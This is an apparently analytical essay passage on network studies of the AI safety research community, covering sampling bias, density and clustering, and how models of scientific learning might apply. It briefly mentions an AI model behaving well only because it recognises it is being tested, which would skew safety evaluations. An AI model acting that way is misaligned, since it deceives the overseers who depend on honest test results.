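The students' hand-picked canon favours well-connected authors, but a random sample of the same size would make the field look less connected than it is. Suppose a field has 2,000 papers and each shares an author with ten others on average. If these ties fall at random, nearly every paper belongs to the giant component. In a random sample of 200 papers, each paper keeps only one of its ties on average, which is too few for a random network to have a giant component. The same field can therefore look almost completely connected or highly fragmented, depending on how the 200 papers are chosen.

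Conference proceedings have a different weakness because they leave out forum posts and many lab reports. According to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey considered the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. The survey may have reached forum users more easily than other researchers. But even if only a quarter of the field shares its work mainly on the forum, a map of proceedings will miss many people or show only a small part of their work.

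The choice of conferences also determines which kinds of safety research appear. A third of the papers Roytburg and Miller analyzed, 2,156 of 6,442, come from conferences on language processing. Their network may therefore be more informative about people who study language models than about people who study robots or formal theory.

The choice of which documents to include can even determine what kind of field AI safety seems to be. The peer-reviewed papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* look like an extension of safety engineering, while the forum posts that dominate Kirchner and colleagues' largest cluster do not. Neither map is wrong, but we can't use either to see how the two kinds of research connect.

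### Dropping people with one paper

Roytburg and Miller included only authors with at least two papers, which excluded 78 per cent of the people in their corpus. Their network keeps 61 per cent of the authors who have worked on both safety and ethics, but only 13 per cent of the safety-only authors and 14 per cent of the ethics-only authors.

Part of this difference is inevitable. Someone with one paper counts as mixed only if that paper covers both fields, while someone with several can also count as mixed by writing about safety in one and ethics in another. The rule therefore selects people who are more likely to connect the fields. Adding the other authors back would probably raise homophily, because someone whose only paper is about safety has no ties to ethics-only authors.

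The rule also removes many newcomers. Almost half of the papers date from 2024 and 2025, according to the yearly counts in Roytburg and Miller's 2026 version, and the corpus lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. A student whose first paper appeared in 2024 had little time to publish a second one that would count. If newcomers are more willing than established researchers to work across the two fields, this network would hardly show it.

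Keeping everyone also means that the students' 95 per cent includes many people whose only connection to the rest of the field is one joint paper. An author with one paper joins the giant component as soon as any co-author is connected to it.

### Ten years of ties at once

The students' map combines papers from 2015 to 2025, so it can connect people who never worked in the field at the same time. Suppose Ana writes a paper with Ben in 2015 and then leaves research. Ben writes one with Cai in 2020, and Cai writes one with Dov in 2025. The map shows a chain of three ties from Ana to Dov. Ana's results could have reached Dov through Ben and Cai, but Dov's 2025 results can't reach Ana along these ties, because her only tie dates from 2015.

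The number of years a map covers can greatly affect the size of its giant component. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) maps transportation research from 1967 onwards and, like Roytburg and Miller, keeps only authors with at least two papers. The giant component held 3.4 per cent of authors when the data stopped in 1975 and 67.4 per cent when they ran to 2025. An earlier study of a smaller set of transportation journals, covering 1990 to 2015, found 58 per cent.

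*Beyond coauthorship* attributes part of the growth after 2015 to a real increase in collaboration between institutions on machine learning. But a component also grows because old ties never disappear from the data. Separating the two causes would require comparing periods of equal length, such as 2015 to 2019 and 2020 to 2024.

The period a network covers is especially important in AI safety because the field's subjects change quickly. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post from 2026, traces when different research directions appeared. It includes very little work from before 2012, then a burst of technical work between 2015 and 2017. Newer directions appear from 2021 to 2024, such as AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. A ten-year network of AI control would mostly cover years in which the subject barely existed.

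### Density depends on the number of people

Density is even less comparable between studies than the size of the giant component. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026), which examines how inventors and organisations collaborate, associates high density with mature or well-integrated fields. But density also depends on the size of the network, as the ring example showed. If N people have an average of k ties each, the density is k/(N − 1).

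| People in the network | Density if each person has 20 ties | Ties each person needs for a density of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 1,815 (authors in the students' canon) | 1.1% | 363 |
| 4,564 (authors Roytburg and Miller kept) | 0.44% | 913 |
| 20,690 (all authors in their corpus) | 0.10% | 4,138 |

Nobody can keep up a working relationship with 4,138 people, so a density of 20 per cent in the largest network would not be a sensible target. Comparing the average number of ties per person would be more informative, provided the studies treat papers with very many authors the same way.

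The size of the giant component depends mainly on the average number of ties per person rather than on density. In a random network of 1,815 people, an average of 3.2 ties each would put 95 per cent of them in one component, at a density of only 0.18 per cent.

Network size also changes what counts as high clustering. If ties are random, two neighbours of the same person are no more likely to be tied than any other pair, so clustering roughly equals density. If each person had 20 ties, a clustering of 0.30 would be one and a half times the chance level among 100 people, but 27 times among 1,815.

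### What survives a change of method

The partial separation of AI safety and AI ethics has the best support. Roytburg and Miller found it in co-authorship, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found it in what papers say about the other field. The second study also included preprints from safety labs, so the result doesn't depend on conference papers alone.

The two studies are not entirely independent, however. All 1,775 of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics papers come from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, which also supplied 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's papers. Up to about three quarters of the ethics papers in the newer study could therefore also be in the older one. Neither study covers the forums.

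The apparent size of the gap also depends on the calculation. In Roytburg and Miller's network of papers, 71.2 per cent of all ties connect papers in the same field. But of the ties that involve a safety paper, only 46.5 per cent lead to another safety paper, and the rest lead to ethics papers. Chance would give 50 per cent for the first figure and about 33 per cent for the second, so both show some separation. A reader who saw only the second figure might still conclude that safety papers have more connections to ethics than to each other.

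The claim that a few brokers hold the two fields together has weaker support. It comes from one study, and it depends on which of that study's networks one uses. Removing the 400 best-connected authors nearly doubled the ratio of ties within fields to ties between them in the author network, but raised it only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the paper network.

Several methods do agree that a few people account for a large share of activity, whether measured by posts on the Alignment Forum, comments on LessWrong, attention on the EA Forum or routes through the co-authorship network. This concentration is not specific to AI safety, since two of the forums also cover many other subjects and most scientific fields have a few very prolific authors.

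Other findings come from a single map. Only the students' study places universities above the labs. The contrast between theoretical work on the forum and applied work on arXiv comes from Kirchner and colleagues' text clusters. Only Toner and Acharya searched for a separate Chinese literature, and ETO's later counts can't confirm that none exists because they leave out articles published only in Chinese.

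### The missing figures

No study reports the density or clustering of separate research agendas within AI safety, such as interpretability or AI control, or how either measure has changed over time. An average for the whole field could hide large differences between agendas. One might be a single close-knit group, while another might consist of many teams that rarely interact.

Comparable figures exist for larger areas of AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides 106,622 papers from 13 conferences into five areas and five-year periods. For 2020 to 2024, the areas' clustering coefficients ranged from 0.32 for general AI to 0.55 for research on the web and information retrieval. Since neighbouring areas differ this much under one method, a clustering coefficient for AI safety would mean little without others calculated in the same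 way.

Much of the necessary data is public because Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered dataset. Someone could assign the safety papers to agendas and measure each agenda in successive two-year periods. The corpus has 1,177 papers from 2020 and 2021 and 3,146 from 2024 and 2025. If the number of authors grew in the same proportion and each kept the same number of co-authors, density would fall by more than 60 per cent without anyone becoming more isolated. The analysis would therefore need to report ties per person, and clustering relative to a null model.

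We also don't know how many of the citations to safety research come from within the field. ETO found that the average AI safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. That could mean that many outsiders cite safety research or that safety researchers cite each other heavily, and we can't tell which from the average.

Finally, nobody seems to have matched the people in a co-authorship network with the people who reply to each other on the forums. Two researchers who look isolated from each other in conference papers may argue every week on LessWrong. The matching would be difficult because many forum users write under pseudonyms, but without that matching we can't say whether the forums connect groups that look separate in the papers or mostly add ties within them.

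## Whether the measured networks meet the models' conditions

In Zollman's model, a link gives an agent all of a neighbour's new results, good or bad, in every round, before the agent's next choice. Even a map that matched people across papers and forums would show only joint papers, citations and replies, which are imperfect stand-ins for such links.

| Tie | What it shows | Links it misses | Links it wrongly suggests |
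|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Both people had access to one set of results | Everyone else who read the paper | Pairs on long author lists who never exchanged results |
| Citation | The citing author knew of the cited paper | Readers who did not cite it, including those who dropped the topic | Authors who copied the reference from another paper |
| Reply | The commenter read at least part of the post | Silent readers | People who argued about an opinion, with no results involved |

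A co-authorship network misses many links between researchers who read each other's work, and includes too many links within large teams. It can also overstate the number of agents, because neighbours in the model run separate experiments and share the results, whereas co-authors usually work on the same experiment. Ten co-authors may therefore be closer to one agent than to ten linked agents, and a simulation that treated them as ten would count one experiment as ten independent ones.

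A citation network is also too sparse, especially where discouraging results made people drop a method. Its citations are to results that someone chose to publish, whereas Zollman's agents share all their results. This difference can reverse the group's typical mistake. If the new option is really the worse one and succeeds 49.9 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 trials will still contain more than 500 successes, with an average of about 513. If agents share only these batches and take each other's results at face value, one neighbour's results raise an agent's belief in the new option about six times as strongly, on average, as the agent's own results lower it. The group could become certain that the worse option is better, a mistake that can't be permanent in Zollman's model.

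A reply network misses even more, because most readers don't reply. Many of its ties also carry arguments instead of results. A comment that a theory is confused may change someone's mind, but it is not a batch of trials, and the model has no rule for weighting it.

All three kinds of tie usually record a single occasion, while a link in the models passes on results in every round. If Ana publishes twelve results in three years and Ben cites one, we know only that Ben has seen that one, whereas a link would have given him all twelve. A tie that recurs year after year would be a better proxy for a link.

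### Whether AI safety is a sparse network

AI safety arguably resembles the sparse networks in which the Zollman effect occurs. The labs keep part of their research private, and different people lead the work on different subjects. If a good method has an unlucky result at one lab, other groups may never hear of the result and so will keep testing the method. Busy forums don't prevent this if no one posts the result there.

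In Zollman's simulations, groups of six wrongly gave up on the better option in 10 to 20 per cent of runs. Suppose that four labs have no contact and each has a 15 per cent chance of making this mistake. The chance that all four make it is 0.15⁴, or about one in 2,000, so at least one lab would almost certainly keep the better option. But the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent, and a lab that makes it stays wrong until it hears from another. Merging the labs would also make the mistake less likely than it is for one lab alone, because the merged group would collect four times as much evidence per round.

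Separate labs also differ from a ring, because people inside each lab share results quickly. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) includes a closer match, which it calls a "clumpy" network, made of two complete networks joined by one link. The joined triangles in the six-person example have this shape. A clumpy network is less dense than a complete one but highly clustered, whereas Zollman's more reliable networks had both low density and little clustering. Separating researchers into labs may therefore improve reliability less than spreading the same number of links evenly.

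Public results weaken the argument further. Suppose ten groups are testing a method and each makes a fifth of its results public. Anyone who follows preprints and the forums' front pages then sees about two results from other groups per round, as many as a member of a ring would. With 100 groups, the number rises to about 20. Unlike members of a ring, readers of the same front page also all see the same results, so a public result that is poor by chance can discourage the whole field at once.

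Researchers who change labs may bring years of private results with them. In the model, 20 batches of evidence that arrive together change an agent's belief as much as 20 that arrive one at a time, so a single move could undo much of the separation between two labs if the person is free to discuss past experiments. This would not necessarily be harmful, since Derex and Boyd's partially connected groups did well by working separately and then combining what they had found.

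Shared training is a more serious problem for the argument, because it can remove the differences that sparse links are supposed to preserve. Four agents with independent random starting beliefs will all start below 0.5 only one time in 16. But if they all learned the same belief from the same mentors, they will all start below 0.5 half the time. When all four start below 0.5, nobody tests the new option, so no arrangement of links can help.

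Commercial interests could even make dense networks better than sparse ones. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which some agents care only about winning the community over to their own view. In that model, better-connected networks did better. A company that sells AI models has a reason to favour the view that its own safety methods work.

The sparse-network reading is therefore weak for the field's published results. It is more plausible for a method that a few labs are testing privately, but outsiders can't tell how many labs are testing it or what they have found.

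### Rival answers to one question

The model also requires the groups to choose between the same options. AI safety and AI ethics mostly don't meet this condition, and neither do many pairs of agendas within AI safety. For example, a developer can use both interpretability and AI control, and evidence that one works is no reason to abandon the other.

Two training methods for preventing harmful answers are a better example if a developer has to choose between them. Only a few teams may be comparing any such pair, and the relevant network is the one between those teams. No existing map is detailed enough to show it.

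Treating the choice of agenda as the bandit problem instead, with usefulness as the payoff, would require researchers to learn at the end of each project whether it had made advanced AI safer. They do not get that feedback, so they cannot count each project as a success or a failure.

### Whether the problems are hard

Sparse links help only when the better option is hard to identify. Many experiments on current models don't seem to meet this condition, because researchers can run thousands of trials. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of test questions after one kind of training and to 8 per cent after another. If researchers ask 1,000 questions after each kind of training, the worse method will look better about 6 per cent of the time. With 10,000 questions, this will happen less than once in a million comparisons. The better option is harder to identify when a problem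 requires training a large model several times, since a team may be able to afford only two or three runs.

Adding more questions to a test doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In the bandit model, results are correct on average, so they mislead teams only by chance. An AI model that behaves well because it recognises a test will bias every team's results in the same direction. Sparse links between teams can't protect against this, because no team has the evidence that would correct the others.

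People can also get an easy problem wrong. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* draws on the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor whose colleagues resisted the evidence for handwashing. The study puts patients' chances of survival at 0.97 with washing and 0.90 without, a difference of 70 lives per 1,000 patients, which is far more than chance variation would produce. Bad luck with samples can't explain the doctors' resistance, so seeing less of each other's data would not have prevented it. The wish to conform, which Zollman's basic model leaves out, is a more likely explanation.

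Researchers can't know beforehand how hard a problem is, but Rosenstock and colleagues found that the Zollman effect was larger at settings where groups took longer to agree. Slow agreement might therefore be a rough sign of difficulty, but it would be a poor one in AI safety, where a debate can also last for years because nobody runs the decisive experiment or because the two sides mean different things by "safe".

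### Results that people read differently

Zollman's agents know exactly how likely each result is if the new option is better and if it is worse, but AI safety researchers often don't. If a monitoring method fails to catch a deceptive model, the method may be useless, or the team may have set it up badly. Two colleagues who disagree about this will draw different conclusions from the same data, no matter how often they talk.

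They may also distrust each other's data. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) studies agents who give less weight to a neighbour's results the more their beliefs differ. In one version, if two agents' beliefs differ by d, and the receiver had expected the reported result with probability p, the receiver treats the report as true with probability

1 − d(1 − p)

instead of with certainty. With d = 0.6 and p = 0.3, this is 0.58. The study used complete networks of 64 agents who ran 64 trials per round, with ε = 0.001. Groups that found the truth took 419 rounds on average with full trust, but 1,575 with this kind of distrust. A densely connected field can therefore learn much more slowly than its ties suggest.

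Distrust does not recreate the benefits of a sparse network either, because those benefits depend on transient diversity, and the disagreement that distrust creates may never fade. In work preceding the study, about half of the simulations with stronger distrust between agents ended in permanent disagreement, with one camp ignoring everything the other found.

### When hidden results help

*Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) explains that fast communication can lock scientists into a misleading idea, while slow communication can leave a good one undetected. Both problems could occur with research that a lab keeps private.

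Secrecy can help the field when a lab tests a good method, has bad luck and drops it. Outsiders who never hear of the result keep testing the method and may find that it works. But if outsiders have dropped the method while the lab keeps testing it and learns that it works, they will go on wrongly rejecting it unless the lab tells them. The lab's extra tests therefore help the field only if the lab keeps testing and eventually shares what it finds.

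Outsiders may also see which methods a lab uses without seeing why. Zollman's survey illustrates the danger with an information cascade, in which people learn from each other's choices but not from the evidence behind them. Several people each draw three marbles from a bag in private and announce in turn whether they think it contains more red or more blue. If the first says red, the others can infer that this person drew at least two red marbles. If the second then draws two blue and one red, the two draws together are either balanced or favour red, so the second may well say red too. Later announcements reveal less and less about what people drew, and the whole group can settle on red even if most of the marbles drawn were blue.

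Something similar could happen if several labs adopted a safety method mainly because a leading lab had. Outsiders would see their agreement as strong evidence, although only one lab might have tested the method carefully. Publishing the choice without the data would then be worse than it seems, because each new adopter would increase confidence without adding much information.

### Measuring diversity of belief

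A sparse network can preserve differences of opinion but can't create them, and differences can also survive in a dense network. In the models Zollman reviews, confirmation bias and a habit of ignoring certain subgroups can help preserve them. Ambition can also preserve differences. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested that scientists who want fame may leave the dominant line of research for a less crowded one, which would spread a community's effort even if everyone saw the same results.

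We therefore can't infer diversity of belief from a map of ties. A survey could measure it directly by asking researchers for the probability that one method will do better than another on a specified test. Asking the same people each year would show whether any differences faded as results came in. Some lab employees might hesitate to contradict their employer, so the answers would have to be confidential.

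The share of work on each agenda is easier to obtain. One way to summarise it is to square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total. Three agendas with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the work give 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6 effective agendas. If the shares are 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the figure is about 1.2. The annual review of technical AI safety could provide such figures if its list of agendas stayed the same from year to year.

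The share of work on each method does not show how strongly researchers hold their views. Ten researchers who give a method a 45 per cent chance of being the better one will all work on something else, and so will ten who give it 5 per cent. Evidence that raised everyone's odds by a quarter would bring the first group back to the method, but the second group's odds would have to rise 19-fold.

Shares of work can also change without any change in belief. If a funder offers more money for interpretability, more people will work on it, whatever they think of its prospects. Researchers may also avoid an approach they think the field should explore, because a failure would hurt only them, while everyone would learn from it. Surveys and shares of work are most useful together, since a gap between them would show that people are not working on what they think is best.

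### Models built on publication data

Several researchers have tried to bring abstract models of science closer to real communities. *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities* (Harnagel, 2018) proposes "mid-level" models, which use real data to set some features of a theoretical model. Its example, about research funding, combines publication data and findings about peer review with an epistemic landscape, a map on which each point is a possible approach and the point's height is that approach's value.

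In Harnagel's model, the landscape changes over time, and different rules decide which projects get money. Lotteries, including a modified form, did about as well as a rule that always picked the best projects. Harnagel took this as a reason to test lotteries in pilot studies. The model covers who gets money but not who sees whose results, so we can't use it to judge whether sparse links would help. It also shows that publication data can narrow down model settings that would otherwise be guesses.

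Chacko, Park and colleagues (2025), in *An agent-based model of citation behavior*, applied Harnagel's approach to citations. They simulated 30 years of new papers, starting from either a real citation network of about 492,000 cell biology papers or a random network of the same density. The program chose each new paper's references by features such as quality, age and existing citations. The resulting citation counts did not show that the real network was a better starting point than the random one. This is only weak evidence that real structure is unimportant, because the simulation added so many papers that the original citations made up only about 6 per cent of the final total. The simulation also did not model beliefs that could be right or wrong.

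*Citation Agents*, a program by Christopher Watts and Nigel Gilbert in the Computational Model Library, combines publishing with a search for better solutions. It reproduces the uneven numbers of papers per author and citations per paper found in real data, but it generates its own networks instead of starting from a measured one. Ventura (2022) used two real collaboration networks to check a model of inequality between scientists. In the model, agents who differ only in their network positions end up with unequal rewards, and similar patterns appeared in the real networks.

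The closest precedent for AI safety is *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, in which Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) ran the bandit model on a network of emails between 1,005 people at a European research institution. The network has 24,929 directed ties, a density of 2.5 per cent. The simulation sent experimental results along each tie in the direction of the emails, regardless of what the emails had been about.

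| Who gave unreliable reports | What they reported | Median rounds until average belief reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Not applicable | 10,200 |
| About a quarter of the agents, at random | Noise | 18,450 |
| The ten with the most outgoing ties | Noise | 10,950 |
| The ten with the most outgoing ties | The opposite of their results | 13,350 |

Ten well-placed people could therefore delay a community of 1,005, but they delayed it much only when they actively misreported their results. Because large networks take so long to simulate, Ball and colleagues stopped each run after 25,000 rounds and ran each setting only ten times, too few to measure how often the group would find the truth. They also did not compare the network with a rewired copy, so the results do not show whether its structure helped.

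In *Network Analysis and Simulations*, Ball, Gore and colleagues simulated learning in a measured network, the historical connections among eight founding members of the Royal Society, England's early scientific academy. They then added the philosopher Margaret Cavendish, first with her real connections and then with connections to everyone. Better-connected people reached the truth sooner on average. This doesn't contradict the Zollman effect, since having more contacts can help one person even if the group would be more reliable with fewer.

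### A test on a measured network

No one appears to have run a bandit model on a network of AI safety researchers. A workable version would take six steps:

1. Choose a question that several teams are trying to answer, and treat each team as one agent.
2. Turn ties into links that point the way results travel, so that a citation becomes a link from the cited team to the citing one.
3. Run the bandit model several thousand times and record how often the teams settle on the better option and how long they take.
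4. Do the same on many rewired copies of the network.
5. Repeat the comparison at different levels of difficulty, such as success rates from 0.501 to 0.55 and batches of 10 to 1,000 trials.
6. Repeat it again with extra links for unrecorded reading, and without the ties that probably carried no results.

Using teams as the agents avoids double counting, and it also matters because the ring's advantage in accuracy nearly disappears in large groups. If all 1,815 authors in *What holds AI safety together* were agents, they would probably find the better option nearly every time in almost any connected network, so the test would show differences in speed but hardly any in accuracy.

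The copies should keep each team's number of links. Chacko and colleagues' random network had the same density as the real one, but none of its papers had more than 1,000 citations, whereas 60 papers in the real network did. So a difference between the two networks could come from the lack of highly cited papers instead of the arrangement of the links. Swapping the ends of two links avoids this problem. In the joined triangles, replacing the links Ana–Ben and Eva–Fay with Ana–Fay and Eva–Ben leaves everyone with as many links as before, but clustering falls from 0.60 to 0, and the share of links within an institute falls from six in seven to four in seven. Zollman's results suggest that the swapped network would be slightly more reliable. If the links come from joint papers, shuffling the authors between papers before building the network would be better.

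The arrangement of links can greatly affect how fast a group finds the truth, even at the same density. *Ignorance in Social Networks* compared groups of 64 agents in networks that all had a density of about 3 per cent. Among runs that found the truth, a star, in which all the other agents are linked only to a central one, took 68,818 rounds on average. A ring took 109,127, and two kinds of partly random network each took about 120,000.

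Researchers need many runs, because even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90 and 92 per cent, they would need about 3,200 runs of each network. That many runs should be feasible with 10 to 30 teams, though the hardest settings may take a long time.

The simulations should also vary the features that network ties do not show. Researchers could give every team at an institution the same starting belief, make a fifth of all results visible to everyone, or delay private results by 50 rounds. If shared starting beliefs change the outcome more than rewiring the network does, surveying opinions would be more useful than collecting more citations.

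Any difference between the measured network and its rewired copies should be judged against the uncertainty caused by missing ties. Suppose the measured network succeeds in 91 per cent of runs and the rewired copies in 94 per cent. If plausible versions of the measured network, with links added or removed, range from 88 to 96 per cent, the data are too incomplete to show whether the field's structure matters. If they range only from 90.5 to 91.5 per cent, the 3-point difference is worth taking seriously, at least for problems as hard as the simulated one.

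Even a clear difference would not be a forecast. *Ignorance in Social Networks* presents its simulations as a way to identify causes, not to predict how a particular group will behave. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that the model's settings don't correspond neatly to anything measurable, but they think such models may be easier to apply in hindsight. A good first case would therefore be an old question that later work has settled, such as whether a certain defence against adversarial examples works. Researchers could estimate how hard the question was, identify which teams tested the defence, and compare the simulated time to agreement with the time the field took.
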